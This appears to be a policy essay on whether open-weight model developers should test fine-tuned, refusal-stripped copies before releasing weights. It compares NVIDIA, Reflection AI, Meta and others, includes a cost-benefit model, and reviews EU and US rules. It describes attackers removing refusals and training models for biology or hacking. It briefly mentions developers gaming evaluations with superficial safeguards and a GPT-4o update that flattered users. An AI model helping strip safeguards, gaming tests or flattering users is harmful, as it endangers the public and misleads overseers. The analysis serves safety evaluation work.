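A company that always stays slightly behind the leader never builds a frontier model by this definition, however capable its models become. Nemotron 3 Ultra seems to fall outside the definition. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* claims that the model is about as accurate as open-weight rivals such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, but doesn't claim that it beats every existing model. Yet *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it the most intelligent open-weight model from an American developer, ahead of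 gpt-oss. The definition gives NVIDIA a reason to skip its precautions for frontier models, though the company doesn't cite it as a reason for skipping a fine-tuning test.

Simkin and colleagues recognize that an attacker with a model's weights might train the model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. For frontier models, they propose giving users fewer ways to do either by restricting fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer, NVIDIA's own fine-tuning tool. This could work on a service that NVIDIA controls, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use other software.

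Simkin and colleagues also accept that there are fewer ways to reduce the risks of a downloadable model. They score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and the difficulty of detecting or predicting it. In their example, a model that could spread disinformation scores 49, which falls to 5 when the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and adds a hidden watermark to the output. People who run the weights on their own computers can leave out the first two controls and probably the third, so the score for their copies stays much closer to 49.

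The risk evaluation section of NVIDIA's framework relies on public benchmarks, expert attempts to provoke harmful answers, and Garak, a program that tries many known ways of exploiting a model. NVIDIA gives Garak the highest priority among its checks before release. Garak helps show how well a model's safeguards withstand clever prompts. WMDP, one of the suggested benchmarks, measures hazardous knowledge. None of these methods measures what a retrained copy of the model could do, and the section doesn't mention testing one.

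Reflection AI, a competitor, published some of the missing biology results in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 37.5% on a newer version of World-Class Biology, one of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. SecureBio reports that a score of 14% is above the average for biologists with doctorates.

### Reflection AI's Beam

Reflection AI, an American start-up, developed Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and other long computer tasks. Turing Post dates the release of its weights to 16 October 2026.

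Under its own Open Safety Framework, the company rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models. This is a marginal-risk standard with no fixed limit, so risk could keep rising through a series of small increases.

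Reflection AI supports the biology rating with much more evidence than Thinking Machines published for Inkling. It ran each test three times on Beam and 12 other open-weight models, with every model set to its highest level of reasoning. The table shows the main knowledge results.

| Test | Beam | Rank among 13 models | Highest score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
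| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52.0% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 1st | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |

Beam ranked first on the pathogen test, but its 0.3-point lead over GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7%, is effectively a tie on a 100-question test. The results fit the claim that Beam has about as much knowledge of dangerous biology as other open-weight models. Beam also scored far above the human references, although Reflection AI rightly warns that answering questions isn't the same as doing laboratory work.

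The method could understate the worst case because the models answered the knowledge questions without tools, whereas browsing accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. It could also do so because three of the tests counted refusals as wrong answers. Reflection AI separated refusals from wrong answers only on World-Class Biology, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time and would have scored 39.8% with refusals excluded. Refusals therefore made little difference there, but readers can't check this for the other three tests from the published scores.

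The account of the biology method doesn't mention a version of Beam without refusals. Reflection AI trained one model for ability and another for safety, then combined them by distillation. The ability model hadn't gone through the dedicated safety training, so it might have refused less than the finished model. Testing it wouldn't have replaced proper anti-refusal training, but it would have been an easy way to check how much ability the safety training was masking.

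Further training is a bigger concern for Beam than it was for gpt-oss. OpenAI expected further training to improve gpt-oss only a little, partly because the model had already been through so much reinforcement learning. Reflection AI reports "no sign of a plateau" in Beam's abilities as it increased reinforcement learning. An attacker couldn't easily continue the general training run, which used about 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. Even at two dollars an hour, a low price for such new chips, that would cost $14 million. But training for hacking alone would need far less computing, and nothing in Reflection AI's results suggests it would fail.

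Beam also seems better suited to hacking practice than gpt-oss was. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while GLM-5.2 scored 81.0. Beam won't necessarily gain as much from further training as GLM-5.2's base model did, but it is less likely to be limited by the clumsiness with long computer tasks that held gpt-oss back. The security company Irregular carried out an independent cyber evaluation of Beam before release. How much that evaluation shows about the worst case depends on whether Irregular tested the model only as Reflection AI planned to release it.

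The estimate for Beam may be closer to the worst case than OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss in one respect, because an attacker may have less missing biology knowledge to restore in Beam. The filters that Reflection AI describes mainly targeted duplicates, personal information and sexual content. The company plans to use filters tailored to individual harms for future models.

### Ai2, Arcee, IBM, Microsoft and xAI

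A published safety framework at least gives outsiders something to compare with a developer's tests. A 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It doesn't list the non-profit research institute Ai2, IBM or the start-up Arcee, but they could still have tested altered copies of their models, since a developer can do that without publishing a framework.

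*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers and found "vague commitments" that make it hard to predict what a company will do. The median score was about 18%, a third of the 54% a company would score if it adopted every leading practice already in use.

xAI has published safety tests for models that it hosts. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers dual-use abilities and says the company tested a nearly final version. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company says it gave outside testers an early version and found that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. If xAI later released the weights of such a model, the refusal results would quickly become irrelevant. The ability tests would still be useful, but only as a minimum estimate of what the model could do after retraining.

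### The developers compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the developer's account of its tests doesn't mention an altered copy of the model. "Not checked" means that the account wasn't checked for this, so it may mention one.

| Developer and model | Date of release | Dangerous-capability tests published | Modified version tested | Reason given for not testing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
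| OpenAI, gpt-oss | August 2025 | Biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Yes, with refusals removed and with abilities trained up | Not applicable |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling and Inkling-Small | July 2026 | Conclusions on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, without scores | Yes, with refusals removed; no training for ability described | None for leaving out ability training |
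| Meta, Code World Model | September 2025 | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No | Assumed attackers wouldn't be experts in developing language models |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Not stated | None; Meta says the model falls outside its definition of frontier AI |
| Reflection AI, Beam | October 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control | Not stated in the biology method; other tests not checked | None in the biology method |
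| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Framework of August 2025 says NVIDIA is developing no frontier models |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Same framework |
| Google, Gemma 4 | By May 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google, Gemma 3 | 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Ai2, Arcee, IBM, Microsoft and xAI, open-weight models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

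Meta's explanation for Code World Model is the only clear refusal in the table, though Meta said it planned to include fine-tuning in future tests. NVIDIA's framework and Meta's treatment of Muse Glimmer are closer to exempting weak models, but neither company says directly that its model is too weak for fine-tuning to make it dangerous.

### When is a model too weak to need a test?

Exempting weak models from testing is right in some cases. A model that can barely write a correct paragraph about cell culture won't help anyone make a virus after a week of further training. Testing every such model would waste money and staff time that a developer could spend on more dangerous ones. But it is hard to decide which models qualify, because "weak" can mean small, poor at general tasks, behind the best model available, or far below a dangerous level of ability.

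Size is the easiest of these to measure but a poor guide to capability. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, an American government report, warns that newer models with fewer than 10 billion parameters can match older ones with more. On the hardest part of the GPQA science test, the larger gpt-oss model scored 76.2%, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 85.7%, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 80.6%, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported by The Decoder. OpenAI thought gpt-oss capable enough to justify a worst-case estimate, yet within about a year the Qwen model had beaten it on this test at less than a tenth of its size.

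General ability is a better guide than size, but it can still mislead. According to FutureSearch, Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's general index. Yet it scored highest in Reflection AI's pathogen test, narrowly ahead of GLM-5.2. All 13 models in that test beat the human reference, including Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion parameters. A developer that exempted a model because of a modest general ranking could easily miss unusual strength in a dangerous subject.

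Under NVIDIA's definition, whether a model counts as frontier depends on how it compares with the best in existence. This comparison can support the argument that a release adds little risk only if attackers can freely use the better model, but many of the most advanced models are available only as hosted services.

Under an exemption based on a fixed limit, a developer could reasonably skip the full estimate if the released model's ability, plus the largest gain anyone has achieved by further training a similar model, would still be clearly below the limit.

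The gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of the margin needed in cybersecurity. Z.ai's further training raised the ExploitBench score by 30 points, from 24.4% to 54.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, scored 76.5%. If that were the limit, another model that could gain 30 points would need to start below 46.5% to stay under it. Of the two GLM models, only GLM-5.2 would qualify for the exemption by this measure.

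The real cutoff could be much lower, because 76.5% is the score of one model rated High, and a weaker model might also deserve that rating. The cutoff could also be higher for an ordinary attacker, who would struggle to match Z.ai's training. And one benchmark can't set the cutoff for all kinds of hacking. But the calculation shows that being somewhat weaker than a dangerous model isn't enough when training can add 30 points.

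In biology, gpt-oss is the most useful reference. OpenAI's modified version of it stayed below High, so a new model that does worse than the released gpt-oss on all the relevant tests would probably stay below High too, if it is no better at browsing or at learning from further training. A developer could skip the full estimate for such a model with some confidence. Skipping it becomes hard to defend once a model matches gpt-oss, because OpenAI's modified version was already about as good as o3, which was close to High.

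In Meta's results, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 beat gpt-oss by about 3 points on the molecular biology and virology tests and by 6 on the pathogen test. Because of these small leads, Google can't rely on OpenAI's result to rule out an altered Gemma reaching High capability, though the leads don't show that it would. Beam also outscored gpt-oss on the virology and pathogen tests when Reflection AI tested both models.

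Cost is a poor reason to exempt the smaller of these models, since a developer could cheaply remove the refusals from a model the size of Muse Glimmer and rerun its biology tests. Training the model to be better at biology or hacking would cost more, mainly because of the data and staff time needed. A developer could reserve this training for models that come close to gpt-oss in biology or can already carry out long computer tasks.

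## Should a worst-case estimate be a condition of releasing weights?

Developers have so far decided for themselves whether to make a worst-case estimate, and few have published one. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. There is a good case for requiring an estimate before the release of any model that might be near a dangerous level of capability, provided the estimate is good enough to identify a dangerous model. Extending the requirement to every weak model would probably not be worth the effort.

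### The argument from irreversibility

The argument for requiring an estimate is that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, and other people will modify the model. The developer should therefore weigh the risk of the modified model, which it can measure only before release.

Even supporters of open weights accept that release is more or less permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter in defence of open-weight models, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o, a hosted model, and gpt-oss, an open-weight one. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous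 version, an option it did not have with gpt-oss because the weights were already public.

The release of a hosted model is easier to reverse than the release of an open-weight model, but the difference is one of degree. If a developer stops distributing an open-weight model, it becomes harder to find, which may put off casual users but hardly affects the people a worst-case estimate is about. Withdrawing a hosted model stops all further use of it unless someone has stolen the weights, though users keep whatever the model has already told them.

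Someone will almost certainly remove a popular model's refusals, and there is some evidence that people will add dangerous abilities too. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and they report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People evidently put work into adapting models for harm when the result is useful to them.

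A worst-case estimate doesn't show how likely the worst case is, so the developer still has to judge how likely it is that a capable person will try to do harm. Even if whoever modifies the model is to blame for what happens next, the harm is no smaller or harder to foresee.

The risk can also be measured after release, contrary to the claim that the developer can measure it only beforehand, because anyone can then fine-tune the model, perhaps with better methods. Measuring it beforehand still matters because a release can be stopped if the result is bad, whereas afterwards people can only be warned. The argument also leaves open who should measure the risk, since a developer could lend the weights to an outside team.

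A worst-case estimate is much more useful before release than after. Whether it justifies its cost depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how good the test is.

### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit V. With probability p, the model is dangerous once modified, in which case releasing it also causes harm L. A test costs c. It catches a dangerous model with probability s and raises a false alarm about a safe one with probability f. The developer would release the model without a test, but cancels the release if the test raises an alarm.

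Without a test, release is worth V − pL on average. The test catches a dangerous model with probability p·s, which avoids the harm but also gives up the benefit. It blocks a safe model with probability (1 − p)·f, which only gives up the benefit. After subtracting its cost, the test adds:

p·s·(L − V) − (1 − p)·f·V − c

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. In every row, V is 100, p is 3%, f is 5% and c is 2.

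| Case | Chance of catching a dangerous model (s) | Harm (L) | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test, permanent release | 60% | 2,000 | About 27 |
| Weak test, permanent release | 10% | 2,000 | About −1 |
| Strong test, release the developer can withdraw | 60% | 200 | About −5 |
| Perfect test, release the developer can withdraw | 100% | 200 | About −4 |

In the first row, catching dangerous models is worth 0.03 × 0.6 × 1,900, or 34.2. Subtracting 4.85 for false alarms and 2 for the test itself leaves about 27.

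If the developer can withdraw the model when harm appears, and so cap the harm at 200, even a perfect test loses money. It would be better to release the model and watch what happens. With these numbers, the test pays for itself only because the developer can't take the weights back. (This isn't a general argument against testing hosted models, because some of them could do enormous harm before anyone noticed.)

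The weak test shows why elicitation matters. With a permanent release, the test has to catch at least 12% of dangerous models to cover its costs. A developer that tested a model by asking it harmful questions it refuses to answer might well fail to catch even 12%. A rule that required a test without saying how hard the developer had to try could therefore cost money and achieve almost nothing.

The example also supports exempting weak models. If the chance of danger is below about 0.6%, even the strong test isn't worth its cost.

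The formula assumes that the developer would otherwise release the model, an assumption that makes sense here only while p is below 5%. At 10%, an untested release would lose 100 on average, so a careful developer would keep the weights private. With the strong test, the developer could release the model if it passed and gain about 7 or 8 on average. Supporters of open weights should find this attractive, because a good test can justify a release that would otherwise be too risky.

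Nobody knows p or L for a real model. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) write that developers, in their reports, and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. That is some reason to set p above zero, but it doesn't provide a value for p.

The main reason to require the test rather than leave it voluntary is that the developer pays for it and loses the benefit of a cancelled release, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model. A test worth 27 overall can therefore leave the developer worse off. Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit of a release, which is 100, and its share of the harm, one twentieth, is also 100. Catching a dangerous model then gains the developer nothing, and running the test leaves it about 7 worse off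 on average.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's response

American companies argued over such rules in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the immediate cause was the Chinese model Kimi K3, which unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models. Some American officials also reportedly wanted to stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

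The companies published their letter on 24 July. According to Fortune (2026), NVIDIA and Microsoft led the coalition, which presented open weights as key to American leadership in technology. PPC Land counted 77 signatories when Anthropic responded on 27 July, and by 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He thinks testing should show whether open-weight models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

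Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which compete with free open-weight ones. NVIDIA sells the chips used to run these models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that either side is wrong.

The two positions are closer than they seem. The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", but it praises rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer could satisfy a testing requirement and still publish most of its models.

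The main conflict is about timing. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but the first demonstrated harm from downloadable weights might come from a model that thousands of people already have. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models.

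Amodei's proposal also has a gap, because he doesn't specify in his post whether the mandatory tests should cover altered copies or what result should prevent a release. A developer could test an open-weight model exactly as it would test a hosted one and still meet the proposal as he words it.

### Cost to small developers

A university group or a start-up may lack specialists in biology and hacking, or a reinforcement learning system as good as OpenAI's. A rule designed around large companies could drive such groups out of open-weight development. In its reply to Anthropic, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

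Most small developers could be exempt, though. Anthropic points to industry proposals that would test only the most capable models, leaving out weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. The EU's rules are similarly narrow. The people who drafted its code for the most capable models assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

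The exemption should depend on what the model can do. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if ten people built it, and a small company can now start from another developer's excellent weights. For the few small developers whose models are capable enough to need the estimate, a government institute could run it or share the cost. In the worked example, society would gain from the test even if it cost 29 instead of 2, so there is room for a subsidy. Developers can also start with inexpensive tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests using these to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and moving to costlier ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying.

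### Dangerous by-products

Making a worst-case estimate involves deliberately training a model for harm. A thief could steal that model, or an employee could leak it. If every developer had to make such an estimate, there would be more of these models, some of them at companies with poor security.

This risk is probably small compared with the benefit. If the altered copy has a 1% chance of leaking, the expected harm in the example is 0.03 × 0.01 × 2,000, or 0.6, against a gain of 27. The developer can also delete the copy after the tests. But a developer with very weak security shouldn't do the work itself, and could hand it to an outside laboratory.

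The fine-tuning method can be dangerous as well as the model, which is why OpenAI published only an outline of its training. Reviewers can see the details in confidence, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests developers might share the most sensitive documentation only with national security authorities. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so their independence matters a great deal.

### False reassurance

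A pass on a weak test is very poor evidence of safety. In the example, a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous before the test. Passing the strong test lowers that chance to about 1.3%, while passing the weak one lowers it only to about 2.8%. In either case, the developer could announce that its model had passed a worst-case estimate.

The damage is greatest when a developer releases a model because it passed the test and would otherwise have withheld it. With a 10% chance of danger, releasing after the strong test was worth a little more than withholding the model, but releasing after the weak test would lose about 88 on average. Requiring a weak test could therefore be worse than requiring none, especially if officials treated a pass as permission to release.

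Developers might also train their models just to pass the required test. Casper and colleagues worry that without common standards for testing altered models, developers will have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A model could resist the fine-tuning recipe specified in the rules but not a slightly different one.

These are good reasons to write the requirement carefully, but weaker reasons to have none, because developers already reassure the public with refusal rates and comparisons between unmodified models, which are even less informative about the worst case.

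### Losing ground to Chinese developers

The open-weights letter warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". If American developers have to test their models and Chinese developers don't, more of the world may build on Chinese weights.

Requiring a worst-case estimate would delay the release of a model that passes and take some staff time. OpenAI did its testing before release, and a delay of a few weeks matters fairly little when the gap between leading models is several months. If a model fails, the loss from withholding its weights depends on what is already public. The requirement could allow release when an equally dangerous Chinese model is already available, as long as it also guarded against a gradual escalation in how dangerous released models are.

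The hardest case is a dangerous American model with no public equal. Blocking the release of its weights might let a Chinese developer publish a comparable model first. But the American company could still sell its model as a hosted service, so it would keep most of its commercial lead. It is hard to see what the United States would gain by being the first to give everyone a dangerous model.

The objection is right that an American rule can't control foreign releases. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China may be possible, at least on preventing biological weapons made with AI, because China also has an interest in stopping them. Until testing is global, a national requirement mostly delays the release of dangerous models, and only where that country's developers would otherwise have released one first.

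### Lost benefits to defenders

The letter's signatories stress that defenders need open-weight models too, just as Hugging Face needed them after the July break-in. A false alarm would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

The worked example includes this loss, since V covers all the benefits of release. With the other numbers unchanged, defensive benefits would have to raise V about fivefold before the strong test was no longer worth running. They might be that large in cybersecurity.

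Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is most worried about biology, where capable models might let people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against one takes years even in the best case. In software, by contrast, defenders can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it within days, though many users are slow to install the fix. A requirement could reasonably be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity, where blocking a model hurts defenders more.

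### Staged release

A developer can also widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes giving a limited group hosted access first, then opening the hosted model to everyone under monitoring, and eventually publishing the weights. Along the way, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's computers, and vetted researchers could study its inner workings. Each stage should begin only when the evidence supports it, and the sequence needn't end with open weights.

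This approach gives defenders a head start and lets the developer learn while it can still withdraw the model. It may also improve the worst-case estimate, because by running a fine-tuning service the developer would see what well-funded customers can achieve, which OpenAI's estimate left out.

Thinking Machines says that fine-tuning access "still captures most of the benefits of openness". If so, a developer may have little reason to release the weights. In the worked example, a permanent release with the strong test is worth about 67 on average. A hosted release with harm capped at 200 has an expected harm of 6, so it is worth more if it delivers more than about 73% of the benefits. Thinking Machines has an interest in its claim because it sells a fine-tuning service, and the signatories of the letter would dispute the claim. They value open weights partly because customers can keep their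 data private and avoid depending on one supplier, which a hosted service can't fully offer.

Some technical methods offer a middle ground between releasing weights and withholding them, but none is ready for large models. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that users run some layers and the developer keeps the rest. This slows the model down, because the two parts must exchange data for every word or part of a word, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encrypting the published weights would let the developer control their use, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of gpt-oss.

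Staged release can't replace a worst-case estimate. People who intend serious harm have good reason to behave well while the developer is watching and wait for the weights, so a monitored stage without incidents is weak evidence about what will happen after the weights are released. The developer still has to decide whether to release them, which is irreversible, and Thinking Machines admits it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. A worst-case estimate is the most obvious candidate for the evidence needed at that final step.

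### What existing rules require

The European Union comes closest to a requirement. European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it undertakes to do several things that together look a lot like a worst-case estimate:

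- Signatories must evaluate models with methods that match the abilities of likely misusers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes this part of the code, which gives fine-tuning as one example of such a method.
- In assessing risk, "the model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.
- Safeguards must hold up against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model.
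- The developer may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for weak elicitation and for later improvements in capability.

The code does not explicitly require a developer to train a copy of its model for harm. It lists fine-tuning only as an example, so a developer could argue that prompts and tools were enough. The code also calls for signatories to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists", which suggests that a developer might not have to make one. Its remedies for an unacceptable risk include withdrawing or recalling the model, but these would do little once people had downloaded the weights, so managing the risks of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

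Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, free and open-source models are exempt from the code's documentation duties only if they pose no systemic risk.

The most detailed American guidance is a draft, the AI 800-1 guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote the guidelines. NIST published the second version in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. The draft advises developers to get the highest score they can from the model on dangerous tasks, including by fine-tuning it. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, developers should allow for the difference when they interpret the results. The draft also suggests testing the model without its safeguards and considering attackers who have the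 weights.

A developer that followed all this advice would produce a study much like OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. But the guidelines are voluntary, and they apply to marginal risk, so they don't set a fixed limit on what a developer may release.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and set thresholds. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. Neither law prescribes worst-case fine-tuning, so developers largely choose their own tests. At the federal level, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and treats the decision to release one as the developer's own.

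An American developer can therefore publish a very capable open-weight model without testing an altered copy. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company could consider a model too dangerous to release openly while another published a similar one after minimal evaluation. The European code has narrowed that gap somewhat for companies that sign it.

### What a usable standard would have to fix

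The standard would first have to define the attacker that the developer should imitate. "Worst case" means very little without a budget, because imitating an attacker with $500 is a different test from imitating one with $5 million. The European Commission's code already defines an attacker in this way for protecting a developer's computers from intruders. Its attacker is a team of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A standard for fine-tuning could likewise specify the attacker's money, time, skills and access to data. It would need updating as training gets cheaper.

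The release condition should also list the minimum set of attacks a developer must try. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible attack would take too much computing power, and that researchers don't yet know which attacks are redundant. A reasonable minimum would be to remove the model's refusals, train it in each dangerous field, and test it with a browser and a terminal. Developers could then add their own methods, which would make the test harder to game.

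The developer should set its thresholds before the experiment and show them to somebody outside the company, which OpenAI didn't do with gpt-oss. The European code calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The standard should also specify the size of the safety margin. Suppose a score of 60 marks a dangerous model, and later work has typically raised such estimates by up to 8 points. The developer should then release the model only if its altered copy scores below 52. Regulators could work out the margin by rerunning old estimates with new methods, which nobody seems to do.

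The tests need to be at least as easy as the real task they stand for, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends for red teaming. A model that fails an easier task would probably fail the real one too, but the developer learns very little when a model fails a harder task.

Outside reviewers should be able to test the altered copy and, ideally, train their own. They also need to be free to publish without the developer's approval, which METR needed. The European code has a better rule for models already on the market, where the developer normally can't delay outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A standard for open-weight models would have to give reviewers similar rights before release, when their findings could still change the decision.

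Finally, some test result has to stop the release. Otherwise, the developer can run the test, describe the outcome as one consideration among many, and publish the weights anyway. The developer would still need a way to challenge a false alarm, because dangerous models are rare and only about 27% of alarms in the worked example concern one. A second test of the same quality should not be enough to overrule the first. If the two tests' errors were independent, the chance of catching a dangerous model would fall from 60% to 36%, because both tests would have to flag it, and the value of testing would drop from about 27 to about 18. To overturn an alarm, the developer should have to use a better test, such as a trial with human participants or a longer attempt by an outside team, and offer the model only as a hosted service in the meantime.
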